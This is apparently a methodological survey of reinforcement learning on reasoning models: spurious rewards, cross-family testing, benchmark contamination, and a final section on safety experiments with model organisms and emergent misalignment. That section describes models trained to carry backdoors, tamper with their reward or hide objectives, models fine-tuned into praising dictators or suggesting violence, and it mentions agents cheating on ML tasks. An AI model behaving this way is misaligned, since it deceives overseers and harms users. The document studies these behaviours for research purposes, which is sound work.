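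Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem raised its MATH-500 score by 5.0 points, and training it on the full set of 1,209 raised it by 2.4. The finding arguably held, since one problem did at least as well as the full set, but both gains were small. Wu and colleagues found no gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from one problem, whether they chose it at random or with the original selection method, while the full set gave 6.1 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, one problem gave 18 to 24 points and the full set gave 30.

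Shao and colleagues also trained other model families on the sail problem and often saw no gain, but they had left out the entropy bonus. Their Qwen2.5-7B reached only 54.8%, whereas the original project's checkpoint reached 71.2% when they tested it. If a change of settings can lower Qwen's score by 16 points, the settings may also explain a failure on Llama.

### Ten base models with one recipe

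*SimpleRL-Zoo* is the best evidence that ordinary training with correct rewards works across families. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models on about 8,000 problems each, using the same training hyperparameters but adapting the prompt, and all ten improved. They also found that training fails if the problems are too hard for the model. The table shows seven of the models, with the average over six mathematics tests and the gains on two of those tests.

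| Base model | Average before | Average after | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 39.5 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | 53.8 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 50.1 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 13.4 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 18.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 3.0 | 13.8 |

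The average gains are similar but spread differently across the benchmarks. More than half of Llama's gain comes from grade-school problems, which Qwen2.5-7B could mostly solve already. Results from GSM8K alone would suggest that the method suits Llama, while those from MATH-500 alone might suggest the opposite.

The models also differed in what they learned. The share of Mistral-Small-24B's answers that showed habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach rose from almost none to about half. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these habits from the start and changed little. A researcher who had studied only those two could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning does not produce new reasoning habits. Mistral-7B's answers also got longer, but they contained incoherent text in several languages.

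Shao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning at this scale mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. The Mistral-Small-24B results are some evidence that this is not true of every model. The model's pass@k rose by 13 to 30 points for k up to 128, so training did more than make occasional correct answers more frequent. Mid-training also matters, since OctoThinker used it to make a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

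### Designing a cross-family test

None of these studies establishes how many families are enough. Two is the minimum for any claim that goes beyond one model, and three is a reasonable target for a claim about language models in general. A method that works on only half of all families would still succeed on two randomly chosen families a quarter of the time, and on three an eighth of the time. The choice of families matters more than the number. At least one model should have a low pass@k on the task, because methods that merely bring out existing ability tend to fail on such models. A second task can serve the same purpose, as SynLogic did for Qwen.

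#### Which models count as independent

Two models are independent for this purpose if they share neither pretraining nor a teacher.

| Pair | Independent? |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No, the second continues the training of the first |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No, the second started from the first |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Tülu 3 version | No, they have the same pretraining |
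| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models | Partly, the pretraining differs but the teacher is the same |
| Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo 2 7B | Yes, as far as anyone can tell from the published information |

A distilled model keeps most of what its starting model learned in pretraining, including any memorised questions or habit of writing code. If a method works on both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version, the result may still depend on Alibaba's data. Chen and colleagues count QwQ-32B as a separate family, but it is another Alibaba model. Their distilled Llama is better evidence, although its relevant ability could have come from either Meta's pretraining or DeepSeek's reasoning.

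#### Control runs

Shao and colleagues recommend spurious rewards as a control in the 2026 version of their paper. The control run should use the same algorithm, problems, number of steps and prompt as the main run, and differ only in the reward. A random-reward run is useful in addition to the format-only run described earlier, because it shows how much of the gain comes from the algorithm and the model's existing habits.

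Subtracting the random-reward gain from the gain with correct rewards gives a rough idea of what the information in the reward contributed.

| Model and test | Source | Correct | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Shao and colleagues | +29.1 | +21.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Wu and colleagues | +30.2 | +16.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Wu and colleagues | +6.1 | −5.7 | 11.8 |
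| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Wu and colleagues | +41.1 | +8.7 | 32.4 |

On MATH-500, the first model gained almost five times as much as Llama from correct rewards, but the information in the reward seems to have mattered more for Llama. The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that the two effects are additive, and training on noise can do damage that training on correct answers does not. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower a score, so the random-reward control needs several seeds.

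Each new model family also needs a training run with standard correct rewards. If both this run and the new method fail, the cause is probably the prompt, the difficulty of the problems or the learning rate, so the result is only weak evidence that the new method doesn't work on that family. The evidence is stronger if the standard run succeeds.

These experiments take considerable but manageable compute. One run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100s, or two days on four. Training the main model with the new method, correct rewards, random rewards and format rewards, with three seeds each, takes 12 runs. Training models from two more families with the new method and with correct rewards, once each, adds four. All 16 runs would take about 32 days on four A100s. The random-reward and format-reward runs on the extra families can wait until the new method shows a gain there.

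#### Wording the claim

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Gain on Qwen2.5-7B, no controls | The score of Qwen2.5-7B rose by so many points after this training |
| Gain on Qwen2.5-7B, clearly larger than with random and format rewards | On Qwen2.5-7B, the method adds something beyond existing habits and format |
| Gain on Qwen2.5-7B but not on Llama-3.1-8B, where correct rewards work | The method works on one of the two models tested |
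| Gain on three independent families, including one with low pass@k | The method worked on all three families tested |

The model's name belongs in the abstract and, if only one family was tested, preferably in the title too. "Improves reasoning in language models" is too broad a claim for any of the first three results. "Works only on Qwen" is also too broad for the third, because testing two models cannot rule out an effect in other families.

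### The case for a single standard model

The argument for testing everything on one model is that it makes papers comparable. If each group picks its own three families, readers can't tell whether one method beat another or started from a model that was easier to improve. Wide use also exposes a standard model's faults. Researchers noticed the odd behaviour of Qwen2.5-Math-7B largely because so many of them were using it. The computing time for a second family could instead be used to run more seeds on the first, which many papers need just as much.

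This is a good argument for including the standard model in every study, but a weaker one for using only that model. Testing Qwen on MATH-500 is a poor way to rank training signals because so many of them do well on it. In Wu and colleagues' results, majority voting trails correct rewards by less than two points in that setting and by 40 points on SynLogic. Someone who saw only the MATH-500 result might reasonably decide that answer keys are not worth paying for.

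Results on the standard model are also less comparable than a shared model should make them, since different groups report starting scores on MATH-500 anywhere from 49% to 65%. For a group that can work with only one family, the random-reward control is probably the best use of the next run. It would have exposed many of the doubtful gains without training a second model.

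## Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is one explanation for why random rewards raised Qwen's scores on MATH-500. If the model had already memorised parts of the test, training may only have needed to get it to recall the answers. Contamination also matters for ordinary studies, because a baseline score on a contaminated test measures memory as well as ability.

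The effect might seem to cancel out when a study compares a model with a further-trained copy of itself, since both have the same pretraining. It doesn't always. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and recalls them at a rate r, and that it solves the other questions at a rate a. Then

score = m × r + (1 − m) × a

With m = 0.5, r = 0.6 and a = 0.4, the score is 50%. If training makes recall more reliable and r rises to 0.9, the score goes up to 65%, although the model is no better at solving problems. Contamination can also hide an improvement. If the model recalled every memorised answer from the start, raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 would add only 10 points instead of 20.

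When a study compares two models, m can also differ. Alibaba and Meta collected different text, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on over a trillion more tokens of mathematics than Qwen2.5-7B, so one model may have seen far more of an old test than the other.

### Answers, questions and similar material

A model that has memorised an answer can give it without solving the problem, which raises its score. Memorising only the text of a question helps much less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete 17 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions word for word when given the first 80% of each, but it answers only four of the 30 correctly when given the full text.

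A model can also score higher after training on material that resembles the test, even if it has never seen a test question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their definition includes indirect forms, such as choosing a mixture of pretraining data because small models trained on it do well on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that explicitly selects data for its resemblance to benchmarks, ranking web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and filtering by rank. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the examples, so most were not copies of the questions.

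*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, cites earlier findings that paraphrased test questions get past filters that look for matching text, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can also leak it. A careful check therefore needs more than a text search. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including MATH-500, GSM8K and two years of AIME, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meaning. That makes about five million pairs, which is manageable. But a group can do this only for data it has, which rules out the pretraining data of Qwen and Llama.

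### The completion test

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, which appeared in July 2025 and later at the AAAI conference, avoids this problem by testing the model itself. The researchers cut each question off after 80%, 60% or 40% of its length and had the model continue the text, using greedy decoding and no chat template. They checked whether the continuation exactly matched the missing part of the question and whether it went on to give the right answer.

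One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which stops before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest word for word and then the correct answer, 7. Given the same text, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each base model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the question. The LiveMathBench version is from May 2025 and is newer than all five models.

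| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 48.2 | 33.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given only 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the questions and Llama completed 0.6%. It is hard to see how Qwen could do this without having seen the questions. The two Qwen2.5 models also differ by 33 points at the 60% cut, so contamination can distort comparisons even between models in the same family.

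The answers are more revealing. These are the percentages that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right, depending on how much of the question it saw.

| Share of the question shown | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.2 | 53.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 63.8 | 53.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 53.6 | 43.4 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 40% | 41.2 | 43.4 | 13.3 | 0 |

On AIME 2024, the model got four questions right whether it saw the full text of the questions or less than half of it. Averaged over 16 sampled answers, its accuracy fell only from 18.3% to 14.2% when the text was cut. Most of its baseline score may therefore come from memorization, which would fit its sharp drop on the 2025 problems.

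The chat template made recall much less reliable. It lowered the MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 50.6% on full questions, and from 53.6% to 20.2% on questions cut off at 60% of their length. A model that has memorised much of a test can still start with a low score, which leaves plenty of room for training to raise it.

#### Larger models and a control

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper from September 2025, Tu, Wu and colleagues applied the test to more Qwen3 base models. When the models saw only the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, the share they answered correctly rose with size, from 26.4% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 58.2% for the one with 14 billion. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion model got none right. Larger models memorise more, but they are also better at mathematics and at guessing what a question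 will ask, so the trend with size alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

Tu and colleagues also ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to check whether Qwen is simply good at finishing questions. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions exactly, a Llama 3 model 19.9% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5%. The mathematics model's large lead over Llama on MATH-500 is therefore not due to a better general ability to complete text.

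### What the completion test can get wrong

The SimpleQA figures also show that models can guess many endings. Questions often end with a stock phrase such as "find the value of x" after stating all their conditions. Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 questions from their first 80%, about the same share as the Llama model completed on SimpleQA. Results from the 40% cut are stronger evidence because much more text is missing.

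The rate of right answers to partial questions also needs to be compared with the rate on complete questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer to 2.4% of MATH-500 questions when shown only the first 60% of each, but in this set-up it answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly. Its low score on partial questions therefore shows that it could not do the task, and is little evidence about contamination. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the partial ones. Some of its right answers to partial questions were presumably lucky guesses, such as small whole numbers.

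The test can also miss questions that were in a model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the questions, but the chat model Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. For the 14-billion-parameter models, the figures are 43.6% and 7.4%. The chat models share the base models' pretraining, so the later training must have changed how they continue a text. Anyone who tested only Qwen3-8B would have found it about as uncontaminated as Llama. It is best to test the base version if the developer has released it. Tu and colleagues point out that even then, the test can miss paraphrased questions and cannot show how much of a benchmark was in the training data.

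### The generated arithmetic set

To find out whether contamination explains the random-reward gains, the researchers behind *Reasoning or Memorization?* needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a program that starts from whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It repeatedly joins two expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The result, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One 5-step problem is

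45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.000365…, and a model will rarely get all the decimals right. A reward of 1 or 0 would therefore almost always be 0, so they used a gradual one. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, 8587 earns 0.50 and 9000 earns 0.48.

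They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, separately for 5-step and 10-step problems:

- With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. It eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.
- With random rewards, training was unstable and any improvement was small. The same was true when they rewarded the model's most common wrong answers. The small gains on 5-step problems faded on 10-step ones.
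- With inverted rewards, which are high when the answer is wrong and low when it is right, performance collapsed quickly.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards, though even with them it did not beat the best of its 16 earlier attempts.

The researchers conclude that contamination is the main reason for the random-reward gains on MATH-500. They argue that the clipping effect described above favours memorised answers, whose tokens already have high probabilities, but not the numbers in a 10-step calculation, whose probabilities are typically around 0.5.

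This does not settle the question, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than being absent from the training data. Long arithmetic with decimals is a different skill, the untrained model is bad at it, and the reward works differently. In the previous section, random rewards also mostly failed on logic puzzles that models could rarely solve. If difficulty is the reason, they would have failed on 10-step arithmetic whether or not the problems were in the training data. A better test would use new competition problems, about 60% of which the model can already solve. The experiment does show that correct rewards can teach Qwen2.5-Math-7B something it could not have memorised.

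### A search for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible for recall. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy further trained with spurious rewards, and called a question "leaked" if the original got it wrong and the copy got it right.

Their most direct evidence for memory comes from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a given text is under a model. While Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 questions and answers together rose, which means it was getting worse at modelling the text in general, but the perplexity of the correct answers alone fell. In Llama, both rose.

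To find the layers involved, they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy the original recovered. The copying worked well up to layer 20 of 28 and then failed abruptly. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to the signal. To check this, they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy in the corresponding test on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

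The original model scored 78% on the same leaked questions in this test, so restoring the layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. The 78% is also a problem for the study, because the original model was supposed to have got all these questions wrong. The "leaked" label evidently depends a good deal on the settings or on the luck of one run. The label also doesn't show that the model had memorised a question, because training could have corrected a wrong answer by stopping the repetition that spoils many of this model's answers. Yan and colleagues treat Minerva as contaminated too, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish almost none of Minerva's questions in the completion test.

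They then built a detector that reads layer 19 and weakens selected neurons only when a question looks leaked. It reacted to 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and 19 of the right answers became wrong. On 330 questions from four other benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, it reacted three times. That is about the rate expected for unfamiliar questions, since they had set the threshold so that only about 1% of control questions would exceed it. The study is reasonable evidence that the model handles many MATH-500 questions differently from new ones, but weaker evidence that memory explains the difference.

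### The case against contamination as the explanation

Chen and colleagues, whose clipping experiments appear in the previous section, argue that contamination cannot explain their random-reward gains. Their training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection drawn from AMC, AIME and two other sources. Alibaba names none of these among its sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so Chen and colleagues believe their training data were clean.

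The argument is weak because it relies on comparing the names of datasets rather than the questions in them. NuminaMath, one of the sources on Alibaba's list, is a large collection of competition problems that includes AMC and AIME questions. The list also doesn't cover everything in the pretraining text, and the completion test shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorised many AMC questions. More importantly, Chen and colleagues measured the gains on MATH-500, and training on clean problems could still improve the model's recall of memorised test answers.

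Their results with other models are a better argument. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is probably contaminated too, but it gained little. Their distilled Llama model did gain, but they write that both its Llama base and its DeepSeek teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so it is not a clean counterexample.

There is very strong evidence that Qwen2.5 saw much of MATH-500 in training, but it is not yet known whether this is the main cause of the gains from random rewards. Memorization, badly formatted answers and existing habits such as writing code probably all contribute, and nobody has yet separated their effects on one set of questions. The evidence of contamination is enough to rule out MATH-500 as the only test of a training method applied to Qwen.

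### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it deals with | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions newer than the model | Memorised questions and answers | Few questions, and they are only new until the next model comes out |
| Generated questions | Memorised questions and answers | Cheap and unlimited, but they test a narrow skill |
| A model with searchable training data | Doubt about whether the test was in the data | Fewer models to choose from, and a text search misses paraphrases |
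| Fine-tuning every model on the same task data | Unequal practice at the type of task | Hours of training per model, and memorised answers remain |

The simplest choice is to test on new questions. They must be newer than any data the developer used, including fine-tuning data, and a group that trains the model further must also check its own data. AIME has only 30 new questions a year, and their difficulty varies, so a lower score on a newer AIME is not by itself a sign of contamination.

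Researchers can search the training data of a fully open model such as OLMo for the test questions. Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation in OLMo 2 7B, and other researchers can check this against the model's published data.

Tu and colleagues propose that any paper claiming better reasoning after RLVR should include, at minimum, a completion test at several lengths, a search of whatever training data are available, and at least one test that shows no sign of memorisation. They would keep contaminated benchmarks only as measures of memory. These requirements take a few hours of computation and seem a reasonable standard.

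#### Giving every model the same practice

None of the first three remedies helps if one model has simply had more practice at a type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to give all models the same practice before testing them. They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights and compared those trained before November 2023 with newer ones. They chose that date because developers' reports from about then begin to mention things like adding instruction data to pretraining. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of size and training length, they fitted

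A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C the amount of pretraining computation, c the point at which models start to do better than chance, and r the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation.

They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics examples, or 200 million tokens.

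| Lead of the newer or practised models, in points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are a check on the method. Giving some of the older models practice gave them about the same lead that the newer models had, and fine-tuning all the models removed it. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, in which the program picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the newer models had a large lead. Memorised questions would be an unlikely explanation, since the questions were the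 same in both formats.

Fine-tuning a model with 7.6 billion weights on the mathematics data takes about 15 hours on four A100s, by the formula 6 × N × D, which is affordable for two models but expensive for twenty. The method also requires the means to fine-tune every model in the comparison and suitable data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge may be costly or unavailable. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) nevertheless recommends the method as a default part of benchmarking, because benchmarks otherwise give contradictory rankings of the same models.

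Scores on reasoning tests depend heavily on the choice of fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They therefore replaced the fine-tuning with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first uses a single example with its answer, and the second uses the test questions without their answers and rewards the model for giving its own most common answer.

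In developers' reported scores, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points ahead of the base model. Wang and Heckel's adjustment removed almost all of this lead, although DeepSeek's distilled model stayed ahead. The reported scores come from different papers with different test set-ups, which probably account for some of the original lead.

Memorised answers remain after practice. If a model has memorised half of MATH-500, training it to agree with itself on those questions will probably make its recall more reliable. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half the questions and testing on the other half, and the scores were nearly the same. But Qwen had probably seen both halves in pretraining. Their adjustment helps separate ability from familiarity with the format, and works best on a new test.

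### New tests and newer models

Open-weight models can do well on competition problems they have not seen. DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, a few weeks before that year's AIME. In the standardised test by Tu and colleagues, with 32 answers per question, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 39.0% on AIME 2025 and the 32-billion-parameter one 55.5%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.6%. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 reached 78.3%, and Polaris-4B-Preview, with only four billion parameters, reached 77.7%. These last two models came out after the exam, so their training data may have included its questions.

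Models released in 2026 may have been trained on AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, so a high score on either no longer rules out memorization. A group that starts from such a model needs questions written after the developer stopped collecting data, or questions of its own that it has never put online. If it wants to keep AIME 2025 for comparison with earlier papers, it should first run the completion test on the base version, with both the 40% and 80% cuts.

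## Safety experiments on modified open-weight models

Many safety experiments change a model and then compare it with the original. A researcher may train a model to give bad medical advice and then ask it about politics, suppress part of a model's internal activity while it answers, or train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text covered a dangerous subject. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its closed models, which is enough to study the effects of training a model to give bad advice. Suppressing internal activity requires the weights, and changing the pretraining text requires the data and training code as well.

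A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, named by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists several kinds, including models with hidden backdoors, models that tamper with their own reward, and models with a hidden objective for auditors to find. The most widely studied kind shows emergent misalignment.

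### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The trained model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in open-weight models, most clearly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

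Most later studies measure the effect the same way. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, and also on the judge and cut-off used to score the answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions they had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

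In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. These datasets had a stronger effect than the code and left the answers more coherent. The paper also showed that a very small change to the weights was enough to cause misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

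Some of that strength comes from the format of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and this cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that a trained model misbehaves most on prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. The test questions resemble requests for advice more than programming tasks, which may be why training on bad advice generalizes so well to them.

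### What to compare the changed model with

Such a study needs at least two reference models, the original and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data of the same form. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports scores for both, for two closed and two open-weight models. Each score is the average alignment on the eight original questions, where 100 is best.

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code | Fall from original | Fall from secure-code copy |
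|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 32.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the closed models' scores, but it lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 11 points. About a third of that model's total drop therefore came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. GPT-4o appears more susceptible than Qwen3-235B when the secure-code control is taken into account, but less susceptible without it.

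The control mattered even more in another of their tests, where the models repeatedly answered a questionnaire while playing various characters. Training on insecure code reduced the consistency of the answers by 75% on average, but training on secure code reduced it by 60%.

#### Data of the same form

The best control for a harmful dataset uses the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) had such a control for 12 of its 13 harmful datasets. The exception was insecure code, which shares less than 5% of its prompts with its control, secure code. Secure code was also the only control that clearly failed. One model, Ministral-3-14B, became considerably more misaligned after training on it, so that model's result for insecure code is hard to interpret.

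The safe and risky training examples also have to match in length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the first round of risky advice, and the second round did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

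Training a model on strange but harmless data can cause some misalignment. After Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on data about excrement gave 4.5%. Researchers who find a rate of 5% after training on harmful data should therefore include a similar control before attributing the misalignment to the harmful content.

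Betley and colleagues also tested a control for insecure code in which the user asks for the same vulnerable code for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, could not reproduce the difference with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-course versions 4.5% to 8.0%. These rates are too low to determine from the judged answers whether the model responded to the apparent intention behind the code.

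#### Ability and coherence

A model that has lost factual knowledge will give false answers, which a judge may mistake for deception. Domingues and colleagues therefore also tested science questions, grade-school mathematics and instruction following, and flagged any model whose average score fell by more than five points. They left out a test if the harmful training data covered its subject. For example, they did not count the 22.6-point drop in GSM8K scores after training on wrong mathematics, because the model had been trained to give wrong answers in that subject.

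Results should report coherence in a separate column because the misaligned rate usually leaves out incoherent answers. Suppose 72 of 100 answers are coherent after training and 18 of those are misaligned. The misaligned rate is 25% of coherent answers but 18% of all answers. If the trained model tends to be incoherent on particular questions, its rate also covers a different set of questions from the original model's. Domingues and colleagues checked for this by recalculating their results on only the items scored for both models, and the pattern did not change.

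### Rates by family and size

Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison of recent models, with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items. For each behaviour they computed

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ the rate after it. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is now bad. The formula can make a modest rise look large. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers 70.3% of the time before training. An average rise of 12.3 points used up 0.123/0.297, or about 0.4, of the remaining room.

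The table gives the average Δ over all datasets and the changes in ability and in the share of coherent answers, in points. The last column gives Δ for making up facts on subjects outside the training data, from a separate check on the models trained to make up facts.

| Model | Average Δ | Ability | Coherent answers | Δ for the trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.995 |
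| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | 0.479 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | 0.930 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.000 |

The harmless controls averaged −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the harmful datasets, so the content of the answers mattered. Insecure code had little effect on these models. Averaged over all eight models, it produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although other tests showed more discrimination.

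The last column of the table suggests that the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, show little emergent misalignment because they hardly learned the behaviour they were trained on, at least on new subjects, and not because they resist its spread. Domingues and colleagues report that training on Qwen3.8-27B converged, and suggest that LoRA affects it less because only 16 of its 64 layers have the usual attention mechanism. The check on new subjects is coarse, with only 23 questions. Still, a fair test of resistance would first adjust the training until every model has learned the narrow task about equally well.

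Schreiber and Goldstein trained one version of GPT-4o and of each of 12 open-weight models on insecure code and another on secure code, setting the learning rate separately for each model. A judge scored the versions' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10. They then measured how much lower the insecure-code version of each model scored than the secure-code version.

| Model | Weights | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
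|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
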